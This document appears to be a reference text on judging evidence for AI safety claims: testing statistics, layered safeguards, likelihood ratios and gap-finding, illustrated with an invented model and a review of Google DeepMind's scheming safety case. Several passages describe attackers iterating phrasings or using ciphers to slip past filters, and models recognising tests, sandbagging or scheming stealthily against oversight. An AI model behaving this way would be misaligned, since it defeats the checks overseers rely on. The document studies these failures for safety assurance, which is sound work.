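Row M1 for the invented model Larch 2 shows how much independence matters. It requires no successful break-in in 200 attempts across ten simulated networks. If the attempts were independent, this result would support a success rate below 1.5%. But attempts on one network with the same tools tend to have the same outcome. If they always did, the 200 attempts would amount to only ten trials, and a clean result would support only a rate below 26%. Adding networks would therefore strengthen the evidence more than adding attempts on the same ten.

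Sampling from real use is hard. Employees write test questions in complete sentences, while customers misspell drug names, leave out the patient's age and ask about two medicines at once. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and engineers have no method for using results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Bloomfield and Rushby add that changes over time, such as software updates and exposure to attacks, can undermine the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

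An attacker breaks the assumptions altogether. Imagine that one phrasing in a million gets a nerve agent recipe past the filters of Larch 2. Testers who try 29,956 phrasings at random have a 97% chance of finding nothing, and could report a failure rate below one in 10,000. An attacker instead changes a few words, looks at what the filters let through, and builds on whatever gets him closer. Once he has found the phrasing, it works every time, for him and anyone he tells. The testers' rate is correct for random phrasings, but it doesn't predict whether an attacker will succeed.

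For this reason, the criterion in row M2 specifies hours of skilled attack but does not specify a failure rate. The attackers' skill matters more than the hours, since a thousand hobbyists working together can put in 300 hours in 18 minutes.

### What testing alone cannot establish

Some claims require failure rates too low to demonstrate with any feasible number of trials. The best-known example is civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

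If an observer starts with no opinion about the software and tests it for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). The test therefore gives even odds that the software will run for another t₀ hours without failing. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, she needs a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by another method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

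Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the test enough. In data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for another program and found that the last fault to be removed would take 340,000 years to appear.

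A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the expected chance of failure is still one in 12, far higher than one in a billion.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that their argument still held, although faster computers had made much longer tests possible. In such tests, more of the doubt is about the test equipment and whether it can recognise a failure. They denied having set a fixed limit for all software, because what can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available.

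Both points matter for chatbots. A developer can easily ask a chatbot 30,000 questions, but a pharmacist who spends a minute on each answer needs 500 hours to grade them. The developer may use another AI model as the grader, but its mistakes then affect the result. If the grader misses one unsafe answer in five, 2,995 answers without a reported failure support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 800 instead of one in 1,000. The weaker claim is acceptable if someone has measured the grader's error rate.

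Testing can thus provide much of the evidence for a claim about everyday errors, but very little for the catastrophe threshold in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which is one chance in ten million a year. Supporting that threshold at 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe.

### Understanding the design

Airliners are certified and have a good safety record, which Bloomfield and Rushby explain by what engineers know before they start testing. The engineers derive requirements from the hazards, check the specification against the requirements and the code against the specification, and show that any code with no corresponding requirement is harmless. If this work makes them 95% confident that the software has no faults, a given number of hours without failure supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long.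 They can also start by predicting only the first year of service. If a few aircraft will run the software for a total of 100,000 hours that year, it needs about 10,000 hours of testing, and each year of good service then supports a prediction for the next.

This approach works only if engineers can explain why the software behaves as it does. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, and nobody can yet explain why it should behave well on inputs unlike its training examples. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this understanding is currently infeasible for AI, so developers have only tests, which are too weak to support the most demanding claims. Some research connects concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but they consider it some way short of what assurance requires. They also object that people who speak of existential risk often offer tests and red teams as evidence, even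 though such a risk would seem to call for stricter assurance than aircraft software does.

Their argument is strong for rare catastrophes but much weaker for ordinary products. They call the failure rates they propose for AI speculative, and few claims about a pharmacy chatbot need a rate anywhere near one in a billion. In some uses, such as Littlewood and Strigini's example of robotic surgery, people make so many mistakes that a moderately reliable machine would be an improvement. The criterion could then be a comparison with human performance, which testing may well be able to settle.

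### Whether layers reduce the burden

Developers can reply that no single safeguard has to be that good. Suppose Larch 2 wrongly answers one dangerous request in 100, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets through both. Testers need 299 clean trials to support each of the two smaller claims, instead of 29,956 to support the claim about the whole system directly.

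The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and they often have a common cause. If one dangerous request in 100 is in a cipher that the model can decode but its refusal training never covered, and the model answers in a cipher that the filter can't decode, both layers fail on the same requests. One in 100 then gets through, the same as without the filter. A model and a filter from the same company, trained on similar examples of misuse, are likely to fail on some of the same requests.

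Conventional software has the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if separate teams wrote them.

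Independence is also nearly impossible to confirm by testing. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and claim a joint failure rate 1,000 times too low.

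For Larch 2, the testers could test the filter on answers that the model should have refused. They need 299 such answers, and since the model gives one in every 100 requests, collecting them takes about 29,900 requests. Testing both layers together takes almost exactly as many, so splitting the claim saves nothing. Red-teamers could collect the 299 answers much faster by looking for weak spots, but the sample would no longer represent ordinary use.

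Layers can still reduce the burden if one of them is simple enough to understand fully. Littlewood and Rushby consider a complex channel backed by a simple one that may be perfect, meaning that it contains no faults. The probability that both fail is at most the failure rate of the complex channel times the probability that the simple one is imperfect. This multiplication holds even for hard inputs, because whether the simple channel has a fault does not depend on the input. If the complex channel fails one time in 1,000 and the simple one has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail is at most one in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* presents the calculation as arithmetic that any engineer can do.

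Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such guards for AI, but it is hard to find one that does not itself need AI to understand the situation. An ordinary navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area. A self-driving car has no such simple guard against every hazard, because the guard would have to recognise pedestrians. The pharmacy could write a short program that blocks any answer with a number above the maximum on the label. The program would block "take 12 tablets" but not "take another handful".

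### Which evidence suits which claim

The table below matches kinds of evidence to the claims they suit. A human trial is an experiment that compares people with and without the model, such as one measuring whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory.

| Kind of evidence | Claims it suits | What to fix beforehand | What it can never show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests with strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability | The model cannot do a dangerous task. | The score that would indicate the ability, and the tools, attempts and extra training allowed | That nobody will get more out of the model later |
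| Red-teaming | Safeguards withstand a determined attacker. | The testers' skill, hours and access, and what counts as a break | That no way round the safeguards exists |
| Human trials | The model gives people little help with a dangerous task, or people can use it safely. | Who takes part, the comparison group and the smallest effect that matters | What people with other skills or more time would achieve |
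| Monitoring data | Failures in real use stay below a limit. | The definition of a failure and how staff will detect it | How many failures went undetected |
| Incident records | A known kind of accident is rare, or a repair has worked. | Who has to report what, and how soon | That no harm occurred where nobody reported any |
| Process audits | Staff follow a procedure. | Which records the auditor will sample and how many exceptions are acceptable | That the procedure prevents harm |
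| Formal proof | A small, exactly specified component always obeys a rule. | The specification and the assumptions about its surroundings | That the specification matches the real world |

Most critical claims need more than one row of this table. For the overdose handover, drills before release and monitoring afterwards can both measure the delay, and an audit can check that people actually work the night shift listed in the staff plan. These sources help most when they have different weaknesses. If the drills and the monitoring both rely on the software's log of handovers, an error in the log affects both.

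Monitoring is more useful when it also covers minor failures, because serious ones are too rare to count. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should keep a metre away from pedestrians. Engineers can use breaches of that distance to spot trouble before anyone is hit. The pharmacy's staff could count the answers about painkillers that leave out the maximum daily dose.

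Sometimes a team lacks the resources to gather evidence that would meet a criterion. It is better to keep the criterion and record the gap than to substitute one the team can meet. Littlewood and Strigini accused the standard for airliner software of making such a substitution, because it required a very low probability of failure but accepted good engineering practice instead, on the grounds that nobody could demonstrate a probability that low. In 2011 they wrote that a decision to proceed on less stringent requirements is a social and political one about acceptable risk, and claiming more than the technical evidence supports does not settle it.

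## Judging how far the existing evidence supports a claim

Someone has to judge how strongly each result supports the claim, because the acceptance criterion shows only whether the result passes. Larch 2 may fail all 200 attempts to break into the simulated networks, as row M1 requires, but this result barely supports the claim if the testers gave the model broken tools.

### Seven checks

A reviewer can save work by making the checks in a fixed order. If the evidence is about the wrong system, for example, it doesn't matter how independent the testers were.

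She first checks the version and setup. In an example from *Assurance 2.0*, a team wants to show that its test oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, is sound. The team validated the oracle extensively on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed a little since then, and the old results don't show how the oracle handles the new ones. Without further information, the manifesto gives this evidence zero weight. That seems slightly harsh, since an oracle that did badly on the previous version would be less likely to be sound now. Still, whenever a developer reuses an AI grader on a new model, it is useful to ask whether the earlier validation applies.

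The next thing to check is proxy validity, or whether the test measures the property in the claim. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends writing one claim about what was measured and another about what is concluded from it. Its example is from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. The engines had fewer holes because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that the fuselage needed armour more. The pharmacy would make the same mistake if it took a low number of complaints as proof of safe doses, because customers who don't notice a wrong dose don't complain.

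The reviewer reads some of the transcripts to check whether the testers ran the test well, because a model that seems to have failed may have lost its connection halfway through. She also looks for a control, such as professional hackers attempting the same ten networks. If they can't get in either, the networks may be impossible to break into, and the model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

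Whether a test result carries over to real use depends on how the two differ. If nobody defends the simulated networks in a hacking test, they are easier to attack than real ones, so a model that fails on them will probably fail on real ones too. But if they also lack careless employees who click on malicious links, the model can't use a method that works for real attackers, and it might succeed on real networks despite failing the test.

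The reviewer then asks who ran the test and what other tests they ran, because people who profit from a good result may stop testing once they have one. The age of the evidence matters even when the model has not changed, since attackers share new methods and a clean result from January may not hold in October. Last, she checks whether anyone else can inspect the records. A company may have good reasons to redact them, but without the transcripts an outsider can't repeat most of the other checks.

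### The likelihood ratio

These checks affect how much a result should change a reader's mind. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. With C for the claim and E for the evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(E given C) / P(E given not C)

The reader multiplies the odds she gave the claim beforehand by this ratio. Suppose she starts with even odds on M1, the claim that Larch 2 cannot break into a company network unaided. If M1 is true, she gives the model a 0.9 probability of failing the test, since a faulty network might let anyone in. If M1 is false, she puts the probability of failure at 0.3, since the ten networks might be unusually hard. The ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so a failure raises her odds to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

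Now suppose the elicitation was weak because the testers gave the model few tools and little time. Even a capable model would probably fail such a test, say with probability 0.75. The ratio is then 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, and the reader ends at about 55%, hardly more than she started with. The matrix entry would be "no success in 200 attempts" in both cases.

A company can run good tests and still produce weak evidence if it chooses which ones to publish. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each of which a capable model fails with a probability of 0.3. The chance that such a model fails at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A model without the skill would almost certainly fail at least one too. If the company publishes only a failure, the ratio of the second probability to the first is again about 1.2.

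Readers will disagree about the starting odds. Someone who gave M1 a 20% chance would be at 43% after the well-run test, and someone who was already 95% sure would be at 96% after the badly run one. The second reader is more confident, but almost none of that confidence comes from the test. Both readers could accept the same ratio for the same test, so the ratio is more useful in a matrix than anyone's final probability.

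### Counting the same evidence twice

If Larch 2 fails a second test with a ratio of 3, and the two tests are independent, the reader multiplies her odds again. They rise from 3:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%.

But suppose the second test uses the same ten networks with new names for the servers. A model that failed the first test will almost certainly fail this one, whether or not it could break into a real network. If the probability of failing again is 0.99 when the claim is true and 0.95 when it is false, the second ratio is only 1.04, and the reader should move from 75% to 76%. If she treats the second test as independent, she will move to 90% even though it gave her almost no new information.

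Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to the first, E₁:

P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁)

The gain is greatest when E₂ would surprise someone who had seen only E₁, but not someone who also knew that the claim was true. Another success after a run of successful tests would surprise neither of them, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which examines a program without running it. For Larch 2, specialists could train the model on hacking tasks before testing it again. If the reader, having seen the first test, would put the probability of the model failing the second at 0.75, or at 0.9 if she also knew the claim was true, the gain from a failure is 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. A failure would then raise her confidence in the claim from 75% to 90%, and this time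 the increase would be justified.

In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a reviewer can still ask whether a single mistake would spoil both tests.

### Confirmation measures

The likelihood ratio belongs to a family of confirmation measures, which philosophers use to describe how strongly evidence supports a claim. Good and Turing used its logarithm as a measure of the weight of evidence while breaking codes in the Second World War. With logarithms, the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up. The table applies four such measures to the tests of Larch 2, with even starting odds and logarithms to base 10:

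| Measure | Formula | Well-run test (0.9 against 0.3) | Weak elicitation (0.9 against 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | log of P(C given E) / P(C) | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Eells | P(C given E) − P(C) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Good | log of P(E given C) / P(E given not C) | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim | The difference between P(E given C) and P(E given not C), divided by their sum | 0.50 | 0.09 |

All four measures are zero when the evidence is irrelevant and negative when it counts against the claim. They can rank middling evidence differently, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to agree about strong evidence. Using more than one is worthwhile mainly because each requires a different judgement. Good's measure, for example, requires an assessor to imagine that the claim is false and ask whether she would have seen the same result. People building a case for their own product rarely do this.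 *Assurance 2.0* advises against using numbers in most cases and says most of the benefit should come from asking the question and answering "low", "medium" or "high".

A positive measure can still mislead when a claim has two parts, because the evidence may support only one of them. Learning that a card drawn from a pack is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from one in 52 to one in four, but the chance that it is red stays at one in two. Similarly, the pharmacy's 2,000 English questions support the claim that the chatbot gives safe doses in English and Spanish, but they may reveal little about Spanish. Bloomfield and Rushby require support for each part separately.

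### When the model recognises the test

The calculations so far assume that a capable model tries to succeed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use and sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested. In some experiments, models also behaved better when they judged that they were being tested. A model that recognises a test of a dangerous skill could do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

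This possibility lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose a capable Larch 2 would have a 50% chance of recognising the simulated networks and failing deliberately, and would otherwise fail with probability 0.3, as before. Its overall chance of failing is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.4, and the reader who began with even odds ends at 58% instead of 75%.

Test awareness matters most for claims about what a model chooses to do, such as "Larch 2 does not exceed its permissions when nobody is watching", because a model that behaves well only under observation would pass every test it recognised. It matters little once a model has demonstrated an ability. If Larch 2 breaks into a network, its success shows that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. Test awareness also matters little for claims about other parts of a system, such as the speed of the pharmacy's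 handovers.

Reviewers should not discard every result in which the model remarks on being tested, because recognising a test does not prove that the model changed its behaviour. They can compare runs with and without such remarks, or repeat the test with material from real use. A difference in behaviour is a reason to give the result less weight. Finding no difference is only mildly reassuring, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the lack of proof against sandbagging as one reason to doubt behavioural tests.

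### A sound argument first

A claim about a whole system depends on several rows and on the reasoning that connects them. For such claims, Bloomfield and Rushby first assess whether the argument is sound and only then consider numbers.

Each step in the argument should be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Any extra condition goes into a side-claim, which needs its own support. The assessors weigh each piece of evidence, and once it passes a threshold they treat the claim it supports as true. They answer each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

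Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply this to a hypothetical argument about cyberattacks. One of its claims is that the developer can take its model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of attack. Three smaller claims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and the emergency shutdown. All three could be true and the model could still be online on the eighth day if staff let a weekend pass between steps. The argument therefore needs a side-claim that staff carry out the steps one after another without delay. The evidence for the shutdown is a successful drill, and a defeater is that staff may not follow the procedure under pressure. Scoring the drill as a percentage would not have revealed the possible delay between steps.

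Once the argument is sound, numbers can help engineers judge whether cheaper evidence would be enough for a less critical system, or which part of an argument would benefit most from another month of work. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, which describes software for this method, uses numbers only for such comparisons and for assessing residual risks, not for overall decisions.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

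Researchers have been trying to calculate confidence in safety arguments since the 1990s. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, six used theories that treat uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and one took weighted averages. Most proposals were supported by little more than an example with a plausible result. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and another had surveyed 21 safety experts after giving them a presentation.

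The two NASA researchers changed the proposers' own examples to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the techniques. The other three had no worked example to build one from.

In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and formal verification supports the claims that engineers have eliminated 20 of them. The technique rated the evidence for overall safety as 0.801 sufficient. When Graydon and Holloway undermined the verification for one hazard, reducing its rating from 0.8 to 0.05, the overall rating dropped only to 0.765, and the technique still accepted the argument. When they merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the overall rating fell to 0.079, and the technique rejected the argument. The result depended more on how someone divided the hazards than on whether a dangerous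 one remained.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that assessors using their method would never reach this calculation. They would see that the claim about the undermined hazard had too little support to count as true. The argument would therefore be unsound, and they would have to correct it before calculating anything.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a similar answer to another counterexample, in which confidence that the list of hazards is complete drops from 85% to 0.1%, but calculated confidence in safety drops only from 89% to 86%. They treat completeness as a side-claim and multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in that claim. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in completeness is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

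The reply works well for a claim that has plainly failed. It also makes the result depend mostly on the people who decide whether each claim is true, and they can be careless or biased too. Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments or historical studies showing that typical analysts get trustworthy results, which a logical answer to their counterexamples does not provide.

Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each part of a seven-part fragment of their argument to reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment. They used two methods from Assurance 2.0, one that multiplies together the confidence in each part and one that adds up the doubts. By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either for general use, because the calculated confidence in the top claim was always very low. Their new method takes into account why a claim has several parts. For example,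 two different tests of the same property can raise confidence, whereas under the older methods every added part lowered it.

The stakes explain why people keep trying. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the risk that remains when the argument itself may be wrong:

overall risk = P(argument is right) × risk if it is right + P(argument is wrong) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose a safety case estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in ten million, but the chance is one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall yearly risk is about one in 20,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, so making the one-in-ten-million estimate more precise would be wasted effort.

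People who work on safety cases are mostly sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views and one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues suggest getting probabilities from a panel of language models instead of human experts, partly because others could reproduce the results. But reproducible numbers can still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable even though it doesn't measure anything.

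Two reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also tried weighing evidence with confirmation measures. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles. The outputs were not directly useful, however, because the probabilities were too subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreements were about proxy validity and transfer. The same is probably true of most matrices. Writing down 0.9 and 0.75 helps a team notice that its test was weak, but the team should not publicize the resulting 54.5%.

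### Numbers, words and colours

The "degree of support" column needs a scale, and each of the common ones can mislead:

| Scale | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, such as 75% | Combining evidence and finding the doubt that matters most | A guess looks like a measurement. |
| Ordered categories, such as weak, moderate and strong | Recording a judgement that nobody could defend to the nearest 10% | People understand the words differently. |
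| Red, amber and green | Finding the rows that need attention | Red may mean that the system failed a test or that nobody tested it. |

Bloomfield and Rushby mention a disaster for each side of the argument over whether to express likelihood in words or numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, decision-makers read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers were seriously concerned about the seals in cold weather.

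Categories are less ambiguous when the team defines them. Bloomfield and Rushby assign 0.99 to "very confident", 0.9 to "confident" and 0.5 to "neutral". If an expert moves from neutral to confident, the Keynes measure is 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm and a reason to ask more questions. A team could also define its categories by likelihood ratio, and call evidence "strong" only if it is at least ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. The scale needs a category for evidence against the claim, such as "disconfirmation", the lowest of the five categories that the reviewers used for Google DeepMind's evidence. It also needs a separate mark for untested claims.

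Barrett and colleagues prefer visual summaries for executives, and colours are fine for this if each one links to the row behind it. But averaging the whole matrix into a single colour or score can hide an unsatisfied item. One of the twelve techniques rates items from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to 2 ("strongly satisfied") and averages them. With equal weights, 19 items at 2 and one at −2 give 1.8, which looks close to perfect.

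Averaging the confidence in each row can overstate the confidence in all of them together, even when each number is right. Suppose a team is 95% confident in four of Larch 2's five rows and 50% confident in M2, the row on nerve agents. The average is 86%, but the chance that all five claims are true is at most 50%, the chance that M2 is true. It could be as low as 30% if no two claims can be false together, because their chances of being false would then add up to 70%.

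Splitting a strong claim into several can also raise the average. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If someone replaces the first with ten smaller claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%, although the weak claim is as weak as before. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because dividing one test campaign into ten should lower confidence in each part. That is true of a test campaign, but people split the rows of a matrix for many reasons, and a company that wanted a better average could split only its strongest rows.

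A summary can instead give the lowest mark among the most critical rows and name that row. If Larch 2 gave outside testers instructions for making a nerve agent, the top line should be "M2 failed", even if the other four rows are green.

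## Finding what is missing, shown on a Google DeepMind safety case

Most gaps in an evidence matrix are harder to notice than an empty cell because their cells contain something, such as a test of an older model or a report that only the company may read. Other gaps don't appear in the matrix because nobody wrote a row for them.

The table below sorts gaps into eight kinds, with examples from the pharmacy chatbot and the invented model Larch 2:

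| Kind of gap | Example | Search that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Nobody has timed the handover to a pharmacist after an overdose. | Reading across the row |
| Evidence for a narrower claim | Pharmacists graded answers in English, but the claim includes Spanish. | Reading across the row |
| Evidence about another version | Employees tried to trick a chatbot that the public never used. | Tracing back from the evidence |
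| No warrant | The developer cites a licensing exam without explaining what it shows about customers' questions. | Tracing back from the evidence |
| Open defeater | The testers of Larch 2 may have missed a method that attackers share with each other. | Building a counter-case |
| Evidence nobody outside can inspect | A company describes a successful security test but shows the report to no one. | Tracing back from the evidence |
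| Expired evidence | The company changed its filters after the last test. | Tracing back from the evidence |
| Hazard with no claim | A parent asks about a toddler and gets the adult dose. | Listing hazards independently |

Some kinds of gap take more work to close than others. A missing warrant may take an afternoon to write, unless the writer discovers that the test had little to do with the claim. A row can have several gaps, so closing the most obvious one may not complete the row.

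### Four ways to search

The quickest way to find gaps is to read across each row and compare the scope of the claim with the scope of its evidence. Any difference is a gap. The reviewer also checks that important words keep the same meaning throughout. In an example from the checklist by Barrett and colleagues, "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the main claims about cyberattacks than in the claims that support them. Each row can then look well supported even though the evidence is about a different kind of uplift.

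To trace back from the evidence, she opens each report, notes its version and date, and finds the rows that cite it. A report that no row cites may be irrelevant, or it may contain a bad result that somebody left out. A report that six rows cite deserves the most attention, since one mistake in it would weaken all six. She also looks for circular reasoning. The checklist gives the example of a test cited as evidence that a model lacks an ability, when the test's designers had assumed from the start that AI systems lack it.

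Neither search will find a hazard that has no claim. That takes an independent list of hazards, which the reviewer should write before she reads the company's list, because afterwards she will tend to think of the same hazards. Collections of past doubts, or defeaters, can help. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sorted the defeaters in six safety arguments into seven categories: faulty logic, operating conditions, invalid evidence, poor requirements, weak design, deliberate attack and uncertainty. In one of their examples, the claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for its flight is in doubt if nobody has calibrated the battery monitor. Six arguments are a small sample, and Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may make it harder for people to imagine new kinds of doubt.

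The most demanding search is to build a counter-case, which *Assurance 2.0* defines as an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends it for finding sources of doubt. For the pharmacy, the counter-case might be that the chatbot will sooner or later tell a Spanish-speaking customer to take an overdose. The person building it has to argue that customers will ask about doses in Spanish, that the chatbot makes more mistakes in Spanish, and that nobody will correct them in time. She has no evidence for the second point. The pharmacy's own matrix has the same gap, so a test in Spanish would help to settle both.

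An author who runs out of ideas can attack the claim, the evidence and the reasoning separately. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists rebutting defeaters, undercutting defeaters and undermining defeaters, the last of which are reasons to distrust the evidence.

People who build a safety case for their own system want the case to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues divide the work as a court does between defence and prosecution. The team first searches its own case for gaps, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Coworkers who did not work on the case search it next, then outsiders do, and the team revises it after each stage. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. They expect the opposing biases to cancel out to a substantial degree.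 This is more likely if both sides see the same evidence, but outside reviewers usually see much less than the AI company does.

### Google DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind published its scheming case in May 2025, in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues about tests of stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's ability to know what it is and where it is running, and to use that knowledge. The case covered the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it pursued aims its developer did not intend.

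The argument has two branches. The first is the claim that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. DeepMind supported this claim with published research and its own threat modelling. The second is the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The evidence is the model's poor results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

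The safety case depends heavily on the claim that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. Suppose a reader is 70% confident that the model lacks stealth and 70% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and treats the two judgements as independent. She can then be 91% confident that it lacks at least one. If either ability were enough for severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both, and her confidence in that would be only 49%.

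The reviewers thought that either ability alone might be enough, for instance because a company can tell a model much of what it would otherwise have to work out. They recommended arguing that the model lacks both abilities. Even the 91% is probably too high, because a model that deliberately failed tests could spoil the results for both abilities at once.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the case, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had more contact with Anthropic when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewers used the method in *Assurance 2.0*. Robin Bloomfield helped to create that method and to write the review,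 so the review's favourable verdict on the method is not independent.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the reviewers wouldn't influence each other. The team then drew a model of the system, made its own list of ways severe harm could occur, and went through the argument step by step. Two members took one branch each and criticised each other's work. Others checked the cited research, weighed the test results and developed counter-cases.

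After the first reading, the reviewers pooled their notes and could already see many of the main problems. The more experienced reviewers had noticed more of them, so a few experienced people could probably find many of the large gaps in a few days. At the end, the reviewers went back to their first notes and found points they had never developed. For example, the case treats an ability as something a model either has or lacks, when the model might have it in part.

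The search of the argument produced 20 defeaters, each attached to the claim it challenges. DeepMind had already identified ten of them, and the reviewers objected mainly that it had left those doubts unresolved.

### The findings as a matrix

The reviewers reported their findings in text, lists and an annotated diagram. The matrix below is a rearrangement of those findings for this reference, so the rows and the labels for the gaps are not the reviewers' own:

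| Row | Claim | Required evidence | Current evidence | Missing evidence | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | The model could not cause severe harm inside the company, even if it was misaligned. | A threshold for severe harm, and a description of the whole system and its users | Examples of harm, and a general reference to internal deployment | The threshold, the description, and an argument about harm that does not involve scheming | Evidence for a narrower claim |
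| G2 | People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need top human-level stealth. | Threat modelling and real examples | A short comparison with human employees | The threat modelling and the examples | No evidence, and an open defeater |
| G3 | The company oversees AI at least as well as it oversees people. | Records of how well reviewers and monitors perform | An assumption | The records | No evidence |
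| G4 | A misaligned model would need at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. | Support for this level as the minimum | Two works cited as expert consensus | An argument from those works to the minimum | No warrant |
| G5 | The model lacks top human-level stealth. | Tests of the system as employees use it, and a check for deliberate failure | Five tests, mainly of the model alone | Tests of the whole system, and the check | Evidence for a narrower claim, and an open defeater |
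| G6 | The model lacks basic situational awareness. | Tests that include memory and repeated sessions, and a check for deliberate failure | Eleven tests, nine of them very similar | More varied tests, and the check | Evidence for a narrower claim, and an open defeater |
| G7 | The case also holds for the model's immediate successors. | Measurable conditions under which it stops holding | An informal limit of four months | The conditions | Expired evidence, once the four months are over |
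| G8 | None. The reviewers could not tell whether the case covers harm from employees' mistakes. | A claim about such mistakes, or a statement that they are out of scope | None | The claim or the statement | Hazard with no claim |

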